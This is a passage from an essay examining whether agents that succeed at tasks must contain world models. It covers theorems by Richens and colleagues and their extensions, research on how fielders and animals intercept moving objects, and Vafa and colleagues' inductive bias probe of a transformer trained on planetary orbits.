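William Bechtel objected that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, since it varies with the speed and the valve responds to it. If he is right, the angle represents the engine's current state, which is far less than a model of its dynamics. The governor is also consistent with the internal model principle. It has no integrator, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load.

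Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, accept that researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can nevertheless interpret any successful regulator in a model-like way. I think this makes the word "model" less useful here, because an interpretation that applies to every successful system doesn't distinguish a solver from a range table.

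### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the strongest recent argument that success requires a model. Their argument starts from the assumption that an agent can achieve many different goals in the same environment.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that never changes. The agent always sees the true state, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an approximation of all these probabilities, so it models the dynamics and not just the current state.

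A simple goal is to reach certain states now, at the next step or eventually, and it can also require particular actions. Simple goals can form a chain that the agent must complete in order, and a goal can offer alternatives, such as "complete this chain or that one". The goal depth n is the number of simple goals in the longest chain. An agent has failure rate δ if, on every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with δ = 0.04 succeeds at least 48% of the time.

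Theorem 1 then guarantees that someone who sees only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, a robot tosses beanbags at a bucket, and half of its tosses land inside. Its goal is either to press the red button and then make 24 tosses of which at most k land in the bucket, or to press the blue button and then make 24 tosses of which more than k do. The robot can't influence how the tosses turn out, so its only decision is which button to press, and the right choice depends on P, the probability that a toss lands in the bucket.

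For k = 11, red succeeds with probability 0.42 and blue with 0.58. For k = 12, these probabilities are reversed. A robot with δ = 0.04 may press the worse button only if its chance of success is at least 96% of the better one's, and here it is 72%. So the robot has to switch from blue to red at k = 12. An observer who increases k step by step and sees the switch can estimate P as 12/24. Under the binomial distribution, a switch at 12 is possible only if P lies between about 0.477 and 0.523. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

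The 24 tosses correspond to a depth of 49, since each toss takes two links and the button takes one. At n = 50, the formula in Theorem 1 gives √(0.5 / (49 × 0.96)), or about 0.10, which is several times the true uncertainty. The formula's value is so large because Richens and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality in the proof, and that inequality holds for any distribution. With δ = 0, it only establishes that the switching point, which is the median number of successes, lies within one standard deviation of the mean. For a binomial distribution, however, the median is always within one success of the mean.

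The paper also gives a second bound for small δ and large n, which shrinks like δ/√n + 1/n. The first bound shrinks only like 1/√n, even for a perfect agent, but the two are consistent because both are upper limits on the error. The second comes from approximating the binomial distribution by a normal one, which is accurate only for many attempts. At depth 50 it gives no improvement over the first. With 500 attempts, the first bound is 0.023, while the second, with the constants from the proof, is less than 0.007.

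The formula implies that even a very unreliable agent has to be well informed if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9, a depth of 501 gives the same bound of 0.10. The agent may still misjudge the probabilities of rare events. If P = 0.01, the bound at n = 50 and δ = 0.04 is 0.02, twice the probability itself. If an outcome is certain or impossible, P(1 − P) is zero and the observer recovers P exactly, because no agent with δ below 1 may choose an option that cannot succeed over one that can. This last case applies to a ball in still air.

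### What a thrower's policy leaves open

The launcher has only one-step goals, in which it fires and the ball must land on the target. Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that an agent which is perfect at such goals need not encode any transition probabilities. Any such agent's policy would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effect, whatever the transition probabilities, because every choice there is equally good. An observer who sees only the policy therefore can't rule out any value between 0 and 1 for a given transition probability.

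The launcher's policy specifies one launch for each target. If we also know that the launcher always hits, we know where those launches land. For example, the shot at 23.7° goes 30 metres. But the policy doesn't determine where any other launch would land. Suppose a second launcher learned to hit the same targets, up to 35 metres away, in a sports hall with a roof 8 metres above it. The flat shots never rise above 5 metres, so the two launchers would have identical policies. Outdoors, the high shot at 66.3° rises 17 metres and also hits the target at 30 metres. In the hall it would strike the roof, so we can't tell from the policy alone where that shot would land.

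Suppose the launcher could also handle this goal: press the red button, fire at 66.3° and hit the target at 30 metres, or press the blue button, fire at 66.3° and miss it. The right button is red outdoors and blue in the hall. A launcher that chose correctly for every angle would have to encode where every shot lands, including shots it would never use.

This example also shows what I find least satisfying about Theorem 1. The either-or goals are questions about the dynamics posed as tasks, so it's not very surprising that an agent which answers them correctly must have the answers. Hardly anyone trains a throwing robot on such goals. Richens and colleagues would reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that many other sets of tasks probably work too. Their result does show that such sets exist, but hitting targets at different distances isn't one of them.

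The extracted model is a list of probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and outcome, rather than a physical law. It has no entry for g, and it contains nothing about other strengths of gravity unless gravity is part of the state.

### Experiments

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from random walks of between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. The team estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using a simpler set of either-or goals. For agents trained on 500 steps, the average error was 0.171 with goals of depth 10 and 0.155 with goals of depth 600. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 between the same two depths.

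All the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about δ. The method still worked, and the average error fell with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts for the worst case. This is encouraging because no real agent has a uniformly low failure rate.

But the experiment can't show that success creates a model, because the agents had one from the start. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its random walk and planned with those estimates. The remaining error fits this explanation well. An agent that takes 10,000 steps over 100 combinations of state and action tries each about 100 times, so its estimate of a probability near 0.2 is typically off by about 0.03. The method seems to have recovered the agents' built-in models almost perfectly, including their errors.

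*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) is more relevant because it studies agents that have no built-in model. They learn Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward that each action will bring. The Bellman equation ties the value of an action to the values of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Each goal provides one equation, so the values for many goals can be used to solve for the probabilities. In continuous environments the theory requires infinitely many goals, but on a simulated two-joint arm, four were enough to extract an accurate model of how the arm moves. Across networks of different sizes, the agents that performed better also had more accurate implicit models, and policies trained on those models did better on goals the agents had never seen.

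That is good evidence that a model of dynamics can arise without anyone building it in. But the evidence is a correlation across one family of agents on one task. The method also needs the agent's Q-values, which a network like the launcher's doesn't compute.

### Hidden states and betting

Theorem 1 assumes an agent that observes the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chose between red and blue by coin toss would meet a weaker requirement while revealing nothing.

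Cifuentes notes that, in the extension to hidden states, an observer can recover the transition probabilities from an agent's choices even if all states look the same to the agent. After pressing a button, a blind agent can act at random and, given unlimited time, will eventually make all the tosses that the goal requires. It needs P and some arithmetic only to choose the button. The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

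Nayebi's approach is to define the tasks by what the agent can observe. The agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will lead to a certain observation. If the chance of that is p, its margin is m = |p − ½|, and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, then its chance of winning falls short of the best possible by a fraction

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

For p = 0.75, an agent that falls short by 4% makes the wrong bet 6% of the time. Only the average over many bets has to be good, which is much more realistic than requiring a limit on every goal. The result is also weaker, because an agent that bets correctly at p = 0.75 would make the same bet at p = 0.95. Nayebi proves that two environments with different probabilities can have the same best bets. To recover the probabilities, an observer has to offer the agent a choice between the bet and lotteries with different known odds.

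Nayebi's result about memory applies most directly to gravity. Suppose a launcher watches one test throw, either on Earth or on the Moon, and then sees the same target in both cases. It must bet whether a shot at 23.7° will fly more than 100 metres, which it will do only on the Moon. If the launcher's memory were the same after either test throw, it would bet the same way and could win only half the time on average. An agent that does well on such pairs must therefore have a memory that differs between the two gravities.

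Of these theorems, this one comes closest to requiring that a thrower contain information about gravity. But a memory with two settings would be enough for two gravities, and neither setting has to contain a number such as 1.62. The result also applies only if gravity varies across tasks. As Nayebi puts it, no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test.

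### Agents that are good at some things

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, challenge the assumption of a uniform failure rate. They prove that, for any δ below 1, a suboptimal agent that chooses its actions deterministically from the current state and the goal will fail by more than δ on some sufficiently deep goal. So the claim that even a very unreliable agent must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough applies mostly to agents that cannot exist.

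They propose to certify an agent one transition at a time. For each transition, they build goals whose success depends only on that transition's probability, and check whether the agent makes good choices on those goals. If it does, the bound on the error is much tighter, at about 0.03 instead of 0.10 for 24 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly optimal routes but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper.

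However, the check compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so the examiner must already know the dynamics. Lu and colleagues argue that this requirement can't be avoided entirely. They prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as good. An observer who assumed that the agent was competent could then recover the false model. We can therefore safely infer what a thrower knows from its throws only for the kinds of throws we have independently found it to be good at.

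### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

These results vary the goals and keep the environment fixed. Earlier, in 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that keeps performing well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, meaning one that represents which variables influence which. The proof again involves finding the points where the agent's best choice switches, here as the environment changes. Nayebi notes that the proof assumes a limit on the agent's worst failures and a policy without randomness.

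Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose the launcher's state includes the temperature and density of the air. Warm air is thinner, so balls fly further in it. To achieve every goal in ordinary weather, an agent needs to know how temperature and density change and how far a ball flies at each combination. It doesn't need to know whether warmth thins the air or thin air causes warmth, because the same transition probabilities fit both. If someone pumps extra air into the hall, the agent does need to know which is true.

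This theorem helps the target-hitting argument most. A launcher that kept hitting its targets as gravity, wind and launch speed changed would have to contain information about how each affects the flight. But the theorem requires a much stronger premise than reliable aim on one field, and training a network under a single gravity gives no reason to think it meets that premise.

### A model in the policy and a model in use

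Richens and colleagues prove that the model can be recovered from the agent's policy. This does not show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else, and they decline to draw conclusions about what the agent "knows".

The gap is large. By Nayebi's count, the proof of Theorem 1 needs on the order of n|A||S|² goals, where n is the depth, |A| the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 50, that is about 100,000 goals. A table could store the right button for each of these goals and then leave the agent to wander at random, as Cifuentes's blind agent does. An observer could calculate accurate transition probabilities from this table, as from any other competent agent, but the table itself neither stores nor calculates any probabilities. In the terms used for the five launchers, the theorem guarantees that the right information is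 present, but not that the system has the same causal structure as the law.

The theorem does constrain training, though. Something had to fill in the table correctly, and Richens and colleagues describe learning such a policy as informationally equivalent to learning the model. If a network is good at goals that depend on the dynamics, the information must have come from its training data, from its designers or from a way of generalising that happened to suit the task. A launcher trained only on flat shots, for example, has no data on what happens at 66.3°.

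## How people and animals intercept moving objects

No theorem shows that a thrower trained under only one strength of gravity must contain a model of it, but a skilled system might still contain one. People who catch balls are the usual example. In *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that a ball player "behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations". Such equations relate a quantity to its rate of change, as Newton's second law does. He added that at some subconscious level, "something functionally equivalent to the mathematical calculations is going on".

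In *Embodied Heuristics* (2021), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer replies that the arithmetic would be easier than the estimates the player would first have to make of the ball's launch angle, launch speed, mass and air resistance. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, show how little information a fielder has early in the ball's flight. In their example, three balls leave at 45° toward a fielder 45 metres away, at about 22, 24 and 26 metres per second. The first lands 5 metres in front of him, the second reaches him, and the third lands 5 metres behind him. After 840 milliseconds their paths have barely separated, yet by then the fielders in the experiment had started running in the right direction for 74% of their catches.

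### Chapman's result

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that a fielder could do this without knowing the ball's path. Suppose a ball leaves at eye height with horizontal speed v_x, air resistance is negligible, and the fielder is standing exactly where the ball will come down. If the flight lasts T seconds, the ball's height after t seconds is ½gt(T − t), and its horizontal distance from the fielder is v_x(T − t). The elevation angle α is the angle between the horizontal and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. Its tangent is the height divided by the distance:

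tan(α) = ½gt(T − t) / (v_x(T − t)) = gt / (2v_x).

For a fielder standing where the ball will come down, the time remaining cancels, so the tangent of the ball's elevation angle grows at the constant rate g/(2v_x) until the catch, where v_x is the ball's horizontal speed. For a ball launched at 20 metres per second and 45°, which travels 40.8 metres, the tangent grows by 0.35 every second. If the fielder stands anywhere else on the line of flight, the tangent does not grow at a constant rate.

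| Where the fielder stands | tan(α) after 1 second | tan(α) after 2 seconds | How it grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres too close to the thrower | 0.43 | 1.16 | Ever faster |
| At the landing point | 0.35 | 0.69 | Steadily |
| 5 metres too far back | 0.29 | 0.50 | Ever more slowly |

The fielder can therefore tell from the change in the rate whether to run backward or forward. Chapman also considered a fielder who starts d metres behind the landing point and runs in at the constant speed d/T, arriving with the ball. The gap between them closes at v_x + d/T, and the tangent grows at the constant rate g/(2(v_x + d/T)). Chapman suggested that fielders might run so that the tangent keeps growing steadily, which would bring them to the ball. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

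The derivation assumes the ball follows a parabola, but air resistance changes the path of real balls. McLeod and Dienes cite an estimate that it can reduce the distance a well-hit baseball travels by up to 40%. They also explain why the running rule still works. The ball's height above the fielder's eyes always equals its horizontal distance from the fielder times tan(α). When the ball comes down to eye height, that height is zero. If the tangent has grown steadily from a positive value, it is still positive and finite, so the horizontal distance must also be zero. The rule works for any steady rate that the fielder can run fast enough to maintain.

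Gravity affects what the fielder sees because it bends the ball's path. But a fielder who follows Chapman's rule doesn't need a value for g, only a sense of whether the ball's image is speeding up or slowing down. The same rule would work on the Moon, without adjustment, for a ball within running range. The solver from the earlier example could hit targets there only because g was one of its inputs. The fielder can succeed across the law's range without anything internal that corresponds to g, and so is more like Watt's governor than like the solver.

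### What fielders do

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers. A bowling machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls at each of them, at varying speeds, so that the balls came down up to 10 metres in front of or behind the catcher's starting position. The catchers typically waited about half a second, then accelerated until the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation was increasing at a steady rate. They then varied their speed to keep that rate steady. In a sample of 42 successful catches, the tangent's acceleration differed reliably from zero in only three.

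Unless the ball was within a metre or two, the fielders were still moving when they caught it, rather than waiting at the landing point. In a second experiment, the machine fired at 64°, which kept the ball in the air for about four seconds instead of three over a similar distance, and the fielder ran more slowly. McLeod and Dienes concluded that the rule brings fielders to the right place at the right time but gives them no information about where or when that is. They didn't rule out that fielders know the landing point but don't use it.

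Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser had proposed a rival rule in 1995, partly because people are poor at judging acceleration visually. When a ball flies to one side, the fielder also sees it move sideways from the point where the batter hit it, through a horizontal angle β. On their account, the fielder runs so that tan(α)/tan(β) stays constant, which makes the ball's image climb along a straight line, called a linear optical trajectory. The fielder can do this without judging acceleration. But a ball hit straight at the fielder has no sideways angle, so the rule does not apply to the balls that McLeod and Dienes used.

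Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren compared both rules with mental prediction of the landing point (Brown University, 2010). Twelve college baseball and softball players wore headsets and chased virtual fly balls around a room 12 metres square. All three accounts predict a catch and similar running paths when a ball flies normally, so the team made some balls follow physically impossible paths through the air. The players' movements fitted optical acceleration cancellation. McBeath later helped extend the evidence for this rule. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite work in which fielders cancelled optical acceleration even on pop-ups, whose paths can be far from parabolic.

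People also seem to use optical acceleration when they stand still. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* cites an experiment in which people judged whether virtual balls would cross eye level in front of or behind their heads. Their response times varied as they would if people were judging optical acceleration.

Gigerenzer popularised a simpler version, the gaze heuristic, in which a fielder watches the ball while running and adjusts speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. He restricts this to balls already high in the air. For other balls, the fielder keeps the ball's image rising at a constant rate. While a ball is still climbing, a fielder who held the angle constant would have to back away from it even if it was going to land in front. In the films, the angle kept increasing throughout the run, but ever more slowly, as it must if the image rises at a constant rate.

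### Prediction can produce the same run

These results are strong evidence against the idea that fielders calculate the landing point once and then run there, but weaker evidence against the idea that they keep predicting it. A fielder who keeps predicting could divide the remaining distance by the remaining time and run at that speed, updating both estimates along the way. That fielder would also arrive at the same time as the ball, still running, and would run more slowly for a higher ball.

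A steadily growing tangent also does not show that the fielder is controlling it. In 2016 Boris Belousov and colleagues simulated an outfielder who has an uncertain estimate of the ball's position and moves optimally given that uncertainty. *Computational elements of natural vision* reports that the simulated runs satisfied both Chapman's rule and the linear optical trajectory, although the model neither measures nor represents the angles in either. The rules may therefore describe how good catchers move without being the method they use. The target-hitting argument has the converse problem, since accurate throws look as if the equations of motion produced them.

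To separate the accounts, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, changed gravity itself. Their model of a fielder estimates the time left before the ball returns to eye height as

T_c = 2sα′ / (gθ cos(α)),

where s is the ball's true diameter, θ is the angle it fills in the fielder's view and α′ is the rate at which the elevation angle changes. Here g is an explicit quantity. A fielder who assumes Earth's gravity when the real value is higher will overestimate the time left and run differently.

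Eleven people provided usable data, each trying to catch up to 900 virtual balls that landed 3 metres from the person's starting position. Gravity was normal, 10% stronger or 10% weaker. Under stronger gravity, people running forward took more curved paths, as the model with g predicts. The optical model predicts straighter paths, and giving it more free parameters did not correct this. Under normal gravity the two models' predictions are almost indistinguishable, which may be why Fink's team found no sign that people account for gravity.

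The estimated influence of Earth's gravity was modest. The best fit to the running paths gave Earth's gravity a weight of 19% and the simulated gravity 81%. When simulated gravity is 10% stronger than Earth's, that mixture overestimates the remaining time by only about 2%. Participants also moved only 3 metres in about 3.5 seconds, a slow walking pace, whereas some of the fielders in the films covered 8 to 10 metres. Aguado and López-Moliner are cautious about what this shows about the brain. They lean toward treating the gravity term as a description of the constraints on good performance, and they allow that optical cues might stand in for a stored value of gravity.

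### Catching in orbit

The best-known evidence for an internal model of gravity comes from an experiment on the space shuttle. In orbit a ball and the cabin fall together, so a ball pushed from the ceiling toward the floor moves at constant speed. Astronauts caught balls launched this way at three speeds, according to SpaceRef's *There's baseball*. Joseph McIntyre and colleagues reported in 2001 that the astronauts began their catching movements earlier than on Earth, as if they expected the ball to speed up.

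A catcher who expects Earth's gravity would move too early in orbit. Suppose a ball is descending at 2 metres per second, and the catcher starts to move when it seems to be 0.2 seconds away. If the catcher expects Earth's acceleration, they will start when the ball is 60 centimetres above the hand. This is the right time on Earth, but in orbit the ball does not speed up, so it takes 0.3 seconds to cover the distance. The catcher therefore starts 0.1 seconds too soon, despite seeing the ball's position and speed accurately.

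The errors were also still present after 14 days in orbit, according to *Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans*. That review argues that visual feedback alone should have eliminated them, since people judge constant speeds reliably and easily intercept targets that move horizontally at constant speed. This is a good argument that catchers don't rely only on what they can currently see, but a weaker argument that they use a stored law of gravity, because a habit formed on Earth could last just as long.

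Such a habit might be to move whenever the ball's distance divided by its speed falls to 0.3 seconds. This works for the ball in the example on Earth without using a value for gravity. In orbit, a catcher with this habit would be 0.1 seconds early for every ball, while a catcher who allows for gravity would be only 0.05 seconds early for a ball moving at 4 metres per second, because gravity has less time to change the speed of a faster ball. To tell the two apart, researchers need to compare the size of the error at different speeds.

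Robin Baurès and colleagues argued in 2007 that people can intercept falling objects without a predictive model of gravity, using visual information that they update until the catch. Defenders of the internal model replied that the nervous system is too slow for this. In 0.2 seconds, roughly the delay that Aguado and López-Moliner assume between seeing and moving, a falling ball drops 20 centimetres further than it would at constant speed. Pure reaction cannot compensate for this, but a lead time learned through practice might.

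If the brain stores a value for gravity, that value is hard to overwrite. *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* notes that people in virtual reality adapt to arbitrary gravities within a few trials but still perform worse than under normal gravity. A launcher with a single adjustable g would need only one informative throw to adjust. People seem instead to have an expectation of normal gravity that practice can partly override.

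### Balls that disappear

Researchers can also make a catcher rely on prediction by hiding the ball. In *Catching What We Can't See* (2012), Bosco and colleagues showed simulated fly balls in a baseball scene to people, who moved a cursor to intercept the ball and pressed a button when they thought it had arrived. During the descent, some balls switched to weightless motion and others to twice normal gravity. In some sessions the ball vanished for a while before landing, and in others it stayed in view.

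Even with the ball in view, people pressed the button too early for weightless balls. At the moment of the press, the cursor was nearly still under normal gravity, but it was moving in one direction for weightless balls and in the opposite direction for heavy ones. This suggests that people were correcting a wrong expectation. *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture* reports that when the ball vanished, people who had never seen the altered flights made the errors expected if they assumed Earth gravity. Those who had first watched such flights in full based their predictions on different information.

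The virtual fielders also relied more on prediction when the ball was hidden. Aguado and López-Moliner hid it for the last 10% of its flight and asked people to press a button when it returned to eye height. The estimated weight of Earth's gravity was about one half in this task, compared with 19% when people were running with the ball in view. These results are consistent with people mostly following the visible ball and using an expectation about gravity to fill in what is missing. They are hard to explain with an optical rule alone, because such a rule has no input once the ball disappears.

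### Dragonflies, flies and fish

Animals with tiny brains intercept prey in very little time. They could do this by proportional navigation, in which the pursuer turns in proportion to how fast the direction to the target is changing. If that direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two will collide. Sailors learn to recognise a collision course in the same way. Gigerenzer notes that the Sidewinder missile also steers toward a heat source by keeping its angle of approach constant. The missile is a counterexample to the target-hitting argument, because its designers know that it hits moving targets without calculating their trajectories.

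Percher dragonflies, which hunt from a perch, catch 83% to 97% of the prey they pursue, according to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*. Their paths look like proportional navigation, but researchers who analysed hundreds of captures concluded that many other strategies would fit equally well. As with outfielders, the path alone isn't enough to identify the method. The dragonfly seems to line up its body with the prey's direction of flight and keep the prey within a cone of about 50° overhead.

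Matteo Mischiati and colleagues tracked the dragonfly's head separately from its body. In 2015 they reported that the head turns to keep the prey centred, compensating for the body's turns as they happen rather than after the prey's image has shifted on the eye. They concluded that the dragonfly steers mostly using internal models of its body and the prey's motion, and reacts to what it sees when the prey moves unexpectedly. This is evidence that an insect can have models of dynamics, but these models concern how its body turns and how prey usually flies, and needn't include how objects fall.

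Other predators may intercept prey without predicting its motion. *Interception by two predatory fly species* found that a feedback controller using proportional navigation was enough to explain the flies' flights. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* found that fish behaved as if they made separate forecasts of their own motion and the target's. *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* reports that human pursuers sometimes turn before their target does, or even when it doesn't turn at all. A purely reactive rule can't produce these turns, because there is nothing yet to react to. Animals that seem to predict and animals that may not both succeed at interception, so success alone is poor evidence for a model.

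### Tests that separate the explanations

In the 1954 World Series, the baseball player Willie Mays turned his back on a long fly ball, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball* describes how this catch was used as evidence that good outfielders can predict the landing point from the first part of the flight. According to Brown University's account, luck may have helped, and fielders rarely turn away from the ball.

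Even if Mays did predict, he may have caught ordinary fly balls another way. In simulations by Belousov and colleagues, the best strategy is to predict when there is little time to watch the ball and to correct continuously when there is more. Hiding the ball can therefore show that someone can predict, but it may also cause them to start doing so. Changing gravity while the ball remains visible avoids this problem. A fielder who uses only an optical rule should make no systematic error, while one who assumes Earth's gravity should err in a direction that researchers can calculate beforehand.

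A thrower can't correct the ball's path after release, so Chapman's rule and proportional navigation, which both rely on feedback, can't guide the throw. The launcher network can't correct its shots either. The way fielders catch balls therefore disproves the general claim that hitting or catching a target requires a model of gravity, but it doesn't explain the launcher's accuracy. The alternative to a gravity model in the launcher is still a stored curve or table.

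A change of gravity can still show what a one-shot thrower has learned, but the first miss reveals little. As with the launcher moved from Earth to the Moon, the next throw, at a new distance, is more informative. Only a thrower whose aim depends on a single internal quantity can use one miss to correct its aim at the new distance.

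## Transfer tests: does a model trained on orbits apply Newton's law to new tasks?

One miss on the Moon provides very little new data, and how a launcher uses it to adjust shots at other distances depends on what it had learned before. Vafa and colleagues built a test for neural networks on this idea. They take a trained network, train it a little further on a few examples of a new task (fine-tuning), and look at its predictions for cases that the examples leave open.

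The reasoning starts from the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, no learning method beats any other on average if every conceivable rule could have produced the data. A method that learns well from few examples must therefore favour some rules over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. Someone who knows Newton's law and sees the force on a planet at two or three points will fill in the rest using distance and mass, and won't consider rules that involve the planet's name. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should have the same bias. Checking for that bias is a test for "same states", in the terms used for the five launchers.

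### The inductive bias probe

The simplest case is a frog on a row of lily pads, an example Vafa uses in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* Suppose there are five pads and the frog starts on pad 1. It calls out "right", "left" or "stay" with each move, and the network is trained only on these calls. The frog is on pad 2 after either "right, right, left" or "right, stay". These two inputs, x and x′, therefore have the same state, written φ(x) = φ(x′).

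To make a new task, the team assigns each pad a 0 or a 1 at random. They fine-tune the network on 100 sequences of calls, each labelled with the 0 or 1 assigned to the pad on which it ends, and record the function f that the network computes afterwards. They repeat this for 100 random assignments, starting from the original network each time. Two scores summarise the results:

R-IB = P( f(x) = f(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

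D-IB = P( f(x) ≠ f(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB measures whether the network respects state, which means giving the same answer to inputs that share a state. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes state, which means giving different answers to inputs in different states. A network that answers 0 to every input respects state perfectly but does not distinguish between states. The team rescales both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

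Planets can be in infinitely many states, so the orbit experiment uses a graded version of the test, with an oracle as the standard. The oracle is a simple model that learns the same tasks with the true state as its input. For any two inputs, the team measures the distance between the network's answers, averaged over all the tasks, and does the same for the oracle. If the network generalises from the true state, the two distances should agree.

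### The orbit experiment

The transformer that predicted planetary positions has 109 million weights. It was trained on ten million sequences, each describing a simulated solar system with one star and up to ten planets. A sequence lists 1,000 positions, recorded either every week or every six months. For each coordinate, the team divided the range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (1 AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun) into 7,000 bins, and the transformer predicts the next bin. The training set contains 20 billion tokens, the units in which a transformer processes data.

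The model's R² of over 0.9999 reflects very small errors. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had simply repeated the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

For the probe, the state consists of six numbers: two for the planet's position relative to the star, two for its relative velocity, and the two masses. Each of the 100 new tasks had 100 examples, and the right answer was a weighted sum of these six numbers, with random weights. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones, so they did not generalise the way the oracle did.

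The team then tested whether the network could predict force, a quantity in Newton's law. They fine-tuned it on the orbits of the Solar System's eight planets, gave it the true force vector at 1% of the positions, and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, while an oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar states did well.

Finally, the team fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of 1,000 predictions each. The formulas could use addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², and the search found exactly this law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. From the network's predictions, it found these formulas:

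| Sample | Force is proportional to | Depends on distance? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | Yes |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | No |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | No |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Yes |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | No |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had constructed a different law for each sample. The table is weak evidence for this, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same set of test orbits, so a single function produced all the predictions. When no short formula fits a function, a search for one can easily return a different bad formula each time. The formula from sample 2, for example, is practically a constant, 0.54, if m₁ is the planet's mass, which was at most a thousandth of the Sun's. The table is still good evidence that the network's predictions followed no simple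 law.

### Does the path reveal the mass?

A planet's own mass has no effect on its orbit here, since it cancels from the equations and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. The force on a planet therefore cannot be worked out from its path alone. If Jupiter moved along the Earth's orbit, the network would receive practically the same positions as for the Earth, although the force on Jupiter would be 318 times stronger. The planets' masses in the training data vary by a factor of 10,000. The size and period of an orbit do, however, determine the star's mass.

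The definition of the probe assumes that each input has one state, but in the experiment with the 100 tasks, the same sequence of positions fits planets of any mass. This is a serious problem for the result, because the oracle receives the planet's mass as part of the state and the network has no way to infer it. Some of the gap between them would have appeared even if the network had learned everything about gravity that its data contained. A fairer oracle would receive only the position, the velocity and the star's mass.

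The force tests handle the problem better. For the Solar System, the team divided all the forces on each planet by the largest force on that planet, which cancels the masses of the planet and the Sun. Each force becomes an arrow toward the Sun of length (r_min/r)², where r_min is the planet's smallest distance from the Sun and r is its current distance. This length varies only between 0.94 and 1 for the Earth, and it never falls below 0.43 even for Mercury, which has the most elongated orbit of any planet in the Solar System.

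The missing mass therefore can't explain why the network failed on the Solar System. But the task needed little more than the direction from the planet to the Sun, which the input positions already determine. If the network can't learn this from about 80 labelled points, it probably has a more basic problem than not having learned the inverse-square law. Part of the problem may be how the team encoded the positions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to splitting the coordinates into bins, which the network at first treats as unrelated.

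For the formulas, the team kept the masses in the target and added the true force at two random moments of every test orbit to the fine-tuning data. This supplies the missing information, because m₁m₂ stays the same along an orbit. If the force is F at distance r, then at another distance r′ on the same orbit it is

F′ = F(r/r′)².

To use this, though, the network has to store a separate constant in its weights for each of the 1,000 test orbits and retrieve the right one, whereas the oracle gets the masses with every input. The team also kept only the test points whose true states were closest to those in the fine-tuning data, which favours an oracle that works by finding the closest states. The oracle's success therefore shows that the search can recover Newton's law from accurate predictions, but not that the network had a comparable chance of making them.

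A rerun addresses the mass objection more directly. The team trained another transformer on ten million pairs of bodies with similar masses and measured positions from each pair's common centre of mass. If one body circles 1 AU from that point and the other 2 AU, the first has twice the mass of the second, and the period then gives their total mass. Working out the masses would be hard in practice for some pairs. Two bodies 42 AU apart with a total of 0.003 solar masses deviate from straight paths by less than one bin in 1,000 weeks. The team also made the test easier by having the network extrapolate only along orbits for which it had seen two answers.

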